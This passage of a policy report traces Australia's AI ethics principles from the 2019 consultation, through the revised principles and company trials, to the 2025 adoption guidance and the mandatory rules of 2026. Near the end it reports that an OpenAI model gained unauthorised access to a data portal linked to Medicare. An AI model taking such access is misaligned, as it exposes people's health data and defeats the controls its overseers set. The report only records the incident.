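Other businesses made narrower points. Ai Group, an employers' association, emphasised that new technology was improving "speed to market, quality and cost effectiveness" for its members. In the submissions Lyons and colleagues analysed, Adobe warned that a duty to review decisions internally could burden small companies. Microsoft wanted explanations to suit the person receiving them. It also thought people should be able to challenge a whole AI system, not just its algorithm, which would broaden the contestability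 principle.

National Australia Bank wanted the same accountability and liability for human and AI decisions. AI would not be subject to special rules, but a bank would remain as liable for an automated decision as for one made by its staff. However, a customer may not be able to tell how an automated system reached its decision, which could make the same rights harder to use.

Clarke proposed co-regulation as a compromise, with government and industry sharing the work of making and enforcing rules, and suggested that the Australian Law Reform Commission might design it. He thought that relying on self-regulation was "at best quaint, and at worst disingenuous", and that those who introduce AI should have to show that it is safe. But he thought people understood the problems too poorly to write detailed protections into statute.

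Certification was another possible compromise, but it was just as controversial. The Information Commissioner's office supported audits or certificates from independent experts, so that individuals would not have to investigate each organisation themselves. Caetano and Simpson-Young feared that certificates would make organisations overconfident, and that established companies could use accreditation to keep competitors out.

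### What contestability meant to respondents

Lyons and colleagues studied contestability because, as far as they knew, no earlier AI ethics framework had made it a separate principle. Henrietta Lyons read all 116 published submissions and searched them for terms such as "appeal", "recourse" and "redress". She found 65 that used at least one, and sorted the relevant passages into themes. The researchers found no clear trend by sector, but each sector had only three to ten submissions, so they would probably have noticed only a large difference.

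Respondents disagreed about why contestability matters. Some valued it for its own sake, and a couple considered it a basic democratic right. Others saw it as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. The disagreement affects how to write the principles. Lyons and colleagues argued that an organisation would find it harder to avoid offering appeals if contestability were a separate principle. If contestability were only one way to satisfy a broader principle, the organisation could offer an explanation instead.

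Most respondents imagined the kinds of review that already exist for human decisions. The Law Council wanted people to go first to the public body that made the decision, then to an independent regulator and finally to a court. For private companies, it proposed internal dispute resolution followed by a regulator. The radiologists' college wanted patients to keep using the existing health complaints bodies. The AI Now Institute was unusual in considering how designers could build protections into the AI system itself.

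Many details remained open. Several respondents asked what counts as a "significant" impact, and the consumer research centre asked who would decide. Others suggested class actions, since an AI system may harm people because they belong to a particular group. No one described how a person would lodge a challenge. Some insisted that a human should review the decision, while National Australia Bank warned that human reviewers could be biased and inconsistent.

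According to Lyons and colleagues, many respondents wanted contestability and the other principles to be legally enforceable. The researchers did not say how many, so their study does not show whether this was the majority view, even among the 65. They also analysed only the passages about contestability, in submissions from people who chose to respond. One of the three researchers, Tim Miller, had contributed to the University of Melbourne's submission, which was part of the sample.

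Their discussion of Robodebt shows why even an enforceable right to appeal may not be enough. People could challenge their debts at a tribunal, and some won because of faults that affected the whole scheme, but many never challenged theirs. The government kept using the scheme despite the tribunal's decisions and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action.

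## How did the November 2019 principles differ, and what became of them?

The government published its revised principles on 7 November 2019. The Department explained briefly that it had studied the responses, then asked AI experts from companies, universities and community organisations to help interpret them. Anna Johnston quoted this account in a November update on Salinger Privacy's website, and added that the Department had contacted none of the people who wrote her joint submission.

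The account does not name the experts or explain which comments led to which changes. The principles' current web page, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019), covers their development only through a single link to background information and case studies in Trove, the National Library's online archive. It is therefore plausible that a submission caused a change it matches, but the match alone does not prove it.

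### The two sets compared

| April | November | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Generates net benefits | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | AI should benefit individuals, society and the environment. The comparison of benefits with costs is gone. |
| Do no harm | None | This is no longer a principle. |
| Regulatory and legal compliance | None | This is no longer a principle. |
| None | Human-centred values | AI should respect human rights, diversity and individual autonomy. |
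| None | Reliability and safety | AI should work reliably for its intended purpose. |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security | Organisations should also keep data secure against attack. |
| Fairness | Fairness | AI should also be inclusive and accessible. The warning about training data is gone. |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | People should know when AI significantly affects them, and be able to find out when they are dealing with it. |
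| Contestability | Contestability | People can challenge effects on groups, communities and the environment, but only significant ones. |
| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility covers each phase of a system's life, and humans should be able to oversee it. |

The principles changed more in content than in their titles. Information Age's *AI ethics framework being put to the test* described the new set as slightly different from the old one, which is fair if you read only the titles.

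The net benefits principle had critics on several sides, so its removal was unsurprising. Caetano and Simpson-Young had suggested wellbeing as a replacement. The new version avoids the net-benefit calculation that Access Now objected to, but offers no other way to make trade-offs. For example, a welfare agency that saved money by harming some recipients should now account for that harm, but has no guidance on how much weight to give it.

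Access Now had wanted a stronger "do no harm" principle, but the November version dropped it. The closest replacement is a note under reliability and safety that systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risks". This wording suits those who had argued that every technology harms somebody. The removal of the legal compliance principle has no obvious origin in the submissions. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University had wanted the framework to go further and identify how existing laws apply to each use of AI.

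Several submissions had asked for parts of the principle on human-centred values. Access Now and the Law Council wanted a basis in human rights, and Caetano and Simpson-Young wanted autonomy included. The Department's notes allow interference with certain rights where it is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate", which is close to Access Now's view that trade-offs between rights should be the exception.

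But the Department may also have taken the idea from overseas. Three days after the discussion paper came out, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its final ethics guidelines. Both the guidelines and the November notes say that AI should "augment, complement and empower human cognitive, social and cultural skills". In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that includes Australia, adopted AI principles with headings such as "human-centred values and fairness" and "robustness, security and safety".

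The strongest evidence that submissions had an effect concerns security. Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics ‘trial’* noted when the new set came out that the Communications Alliance had asked for a separate security principle. CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial* summarised the responses and listed more attention to security among the main requests. The notes also recommend resilience to adversarial attacks, such as the altered pixels that the University of Melbourne had warned about.

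The changes to fairness also match requests. The University of Melbourne had asked for accessibility, and ACCAN's *AI Ethics Framework*, a summary of the consumer group's submission, mentions inclusive design. The Department's reason for removing the warning about training data is less clear, since biased data probably caused Amazon's recruitment problem.

Clarke had complained that the April text on explainability required no explanation. The November notes call for "reasonable justifications" of a system's outcomes, including the key factors behind a decision. They also list what users, accident investigators, courts and others each need to know, which fits Microsoft's request for explanations that suit the recipient.

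The main text on transparency later became slightly weaker. In Computerworld's 2019 copy, disclosure is meant "to ensure people know" when AI significantly affects them. By August 2021 the wording was "so people can understand", which sounds more like an opportunity than a guarantee.

The Department kept contestability limited to significant effects, as in chapter 7 of the discussion paper and as the Communications Alliance wanted. It replaced "algorithm" with "AI system", which matches Microsoft's submission, and extended the principle to groups. Some respondents had suggested class actions because of the problems groups faced. According to the notes, the meaning of "significant" depends on the context. The consumer research centre's question about who would decide remains unanswered.

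Respondents had disagreed about whether a human should review automated decisions. The new accountability principle only requires human oversight to be "enabled", which both sides could probably accept. The Department did not adopt the Communications Alliance's proposal to limit accountability to foreseeable effects.

Finally, the November principles replaced "must" with "should". Seven of the eight April principles had contained "must". In the November version it appears only once, in the notes, where those accountable "must consider" how much human oversight a system needs. The change had no legal effect because both sets were voluntary, but it moved the text further from the enforceable rules that the Law Council had requested.

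### The case for a short list

The government published the November principles without the toolkit or the risk matrix, even in corrected form. Computerworld reported that the government had also released a guide to applying the principles, and Karen Andrews, still the responsible minister, promised to "build tools to support AI development and adoption".

Johnston thought the principles were too general to guide anyone, calling them "motherhood statements" (claims that nobody would dispute) and "valueless statements of the bleeding obvious". In her view, the Department had responded to criticism of its account of privacy law by avoiding the law altogether. The principles did not address whether organisations should use personal data to train AI. She also complained that the only suggestion for protecting privacy was anonymisation, which she found as simplistic as the discussion paper's reliance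 on consent.

Some of this is exaggerated. In its notes, the Department gives anonymisation as an example and asks for proper data governance. Johnston wrote that the principles did not begin to address effects on autonomy, but one of them explicitly protects it. Her main point still seems right. A hospital that wants to train an AI system on patient records would learn from the principles that it should respect privacy, but not whether it may use the records.

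Making the government's case in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, Andrews argued that the principles would encourage high ethical standards and help build public trust. She called agreement on them "a big step forward in setting our shared expectations". The principles would complement existing regulation, not replace it. CMO described respondents to the consultation as largely in favour of a flexible approach based on principles, but they also wanted practical guidance on how to apply the principles.

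A short list of principles can cover both a banking app and a hospital scanner without going out of date, but two organisations can claim to follow it while doing very different things. To address this, the government had companies try the principles out.

### The company trial

Five companies signed up in November 2019: National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft, and Flamingo AI, which made AI assistants. Insurance Australia Group had joined by the time the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources published *An AI Action Plan for all Australians* (2020). All six were businesses, although the principles were for governments too.

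Commonwealth Bank applied the principles while designing Bill Sense, a feature of its app, according to Business Chief's *CBA is testing the federal government's AI ethics principles*. Telstra tested them on two AI systems and wrote a case study, according to IBRS's *Case Studies in AI Ethics*.

CommBank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021) summarised the government's findings. Companies that bought AI recognised that they could not outsource their accountability for it. They relied on their own checks and on what the vendor told them about how the model made decisions, what data it had learned from and where it might fail. Developers found it hard to manage a system's ethical effects once a customer controlled it, which supports the Communications Alliance's argument that developers cannot foresee everything others will do with their work.

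The companies also found some principles harder to apply than others. They gave fairness as an example because it is difficult to judge and measure, as the dispute over COMPAS had already shown. The other lessons were mostly about management, such as educating staff and including AI in existing risk assessments.

These findings are sensible but weak evidence that the principles work. The companies volunteered, and the bank's summary does not mention any system that a company changed or abandoned because of the principles. It also contains nothing about the customers the systems affected.

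The trial did not resolve how to put the principles into practice. iTnews' *Many Australian businesses stuck in building responsible AI programs* later reported that many business leaders understood AI's commercial opportunities but were unsure how to use it responsibly. CSIRO responded with a report of practical methods based on the eight principles. It suggested impact assessments, pilot studies and staff training, some of which were already in the 2019 toolkit.

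### Use inside government

The principles had more influence on government agencies. In June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments announced the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which is based on the eight principles. Assurance here means checking that a system works as intended and meets ethical standards.

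The federal Digital Transformation Agency then tested an impact assessment that turned the principles into questions. According to the agency's *Context, data and rationale*, officials had to say how they would define and measure fairness, who would be accountable, and how they would make a system transparent and open to challenge. An agency planning to score teachers with software, for example, would have to choose a measure of fairness rather than just say that it supported fairness.

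This is much closer to practical guidance than the November 2019 principles, although an official's written answer gives the teacher no rights. In November 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) was preparing a revised version with clearer guidance and more flexibility. The agency stressed that the assessment would complement agencies' existing risk processes.

A separate policy for federal agencies, in force since September 2024, has compulsory parts that require agencies to meet standards of accountability and transparency for their use of AI.

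### From eight principles to six practices

In 2024 the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard for businesses, which set out ten practices, called "guardrails", for using AI. That September it also proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses, which would have given the Law Council and others much of what they had asked for in 2019.

The compulsory version did not become law. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), published in December, the government chose to keep existing laws as the foundation and add voluntary guidance and targeted changes. It also announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. The Australian Government (2026) confirmed in March that the institute "will not be a regulator". The institute's budget was $29.8 million over four years, almost exactly what the 2018 budget provided for all its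 AI measures.

The voluntary standard had already changed by then. On 21 October 2025 the government released the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended them to developers:

| Practice | Example | Closest November principle |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Make a specific person accountable for every AI system. | Accountability |
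| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Identify who a system may affect, and give people a way to challenge decisions. | Fairness, contestability |
| Measure and manage risks | Screen for uses that pose an unacceptable risk. | Reliability and safety |
| Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems and tell people when they are dealing with AI. | Transparency and explainability |
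| Test and monitor | Ask suppliers to prove that they have tested a system properly. | Reliability and safety, security |
| Maintain human control | Make sure a person can pause or shut down a system. | Accountability (human oversight) |

The matches in the last column are approximate because the National AI Centre did not publish this comparison in the guidance. The practices are more useful to a manager than the principles. An auditor can check whether a company has a register of AI systems more easily than whether it respects human rights.

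The guidance also improves on the November contestability principle, which required a process only when an effect was significant. Under the guidance, organisations should match the strength of their complaint channels to the seriousness of the effect. A shop might only need an email address for complaints about its product recommendations, while a lender that automatically rejects applicants would need a proper review.

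The introductory version of the guidance drops any mention of human rights or the environment, and it leaves privacy mostly to an organisation's other policies. It calls for organisations to assess harmful effects, but not to consider whether a system is worth having at all, which was the first question in both earlier lists.

### Where the principles stand in late 2026

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources now describes the principles in the past tense. On a page it updated on 2 December 2025, it says that they "guided businesses and governments" and that the new guidance "evolves" both the ten guardrails and the eight principles. It does not say that the government has withdrawn the principles. The Department says its own use of AI follows the six practices.

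Other parts of government still use the principles. APS Academy's *AI Ethics principles*, a training page for federal public servants updated in July 2026, calls them voluntary but "important to consider when making any AI decisions in your workplace". In practice, the guidance has replaced the principles for businesses but not for public servants.

The government's preference for voluntary rules has weakened considerably since then. In July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese announced national AI standards that would be "Clear, consistent and mandatory", with legislation planned for early 2027 (*AI in Australia's interests*, 2026). Most of the details he gave were about copyright and data centres' use of power and water. Days later the government listed its consumer safety priorities, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) summarises. They include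 a legal duty of care for AI companies and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, a reform that grew out of the royal commission into Robodebt.

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government responded on 10 November by announcing a regulator for companies that develop the most advanced AI. These companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. The regulator still needs legislation, and the announced duties do not cover the many businesses and agencies that use these companies' products.

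From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use, if those decisions affect people's rights or interests. This makes a small part of the transparency principle compulsory. A customer could learn from their bank's policy that it automates loan decisions, but the bank would not have to explain how the system decided their own loan application. The government was still considering a right to request that information when it responded to the Senate in March.
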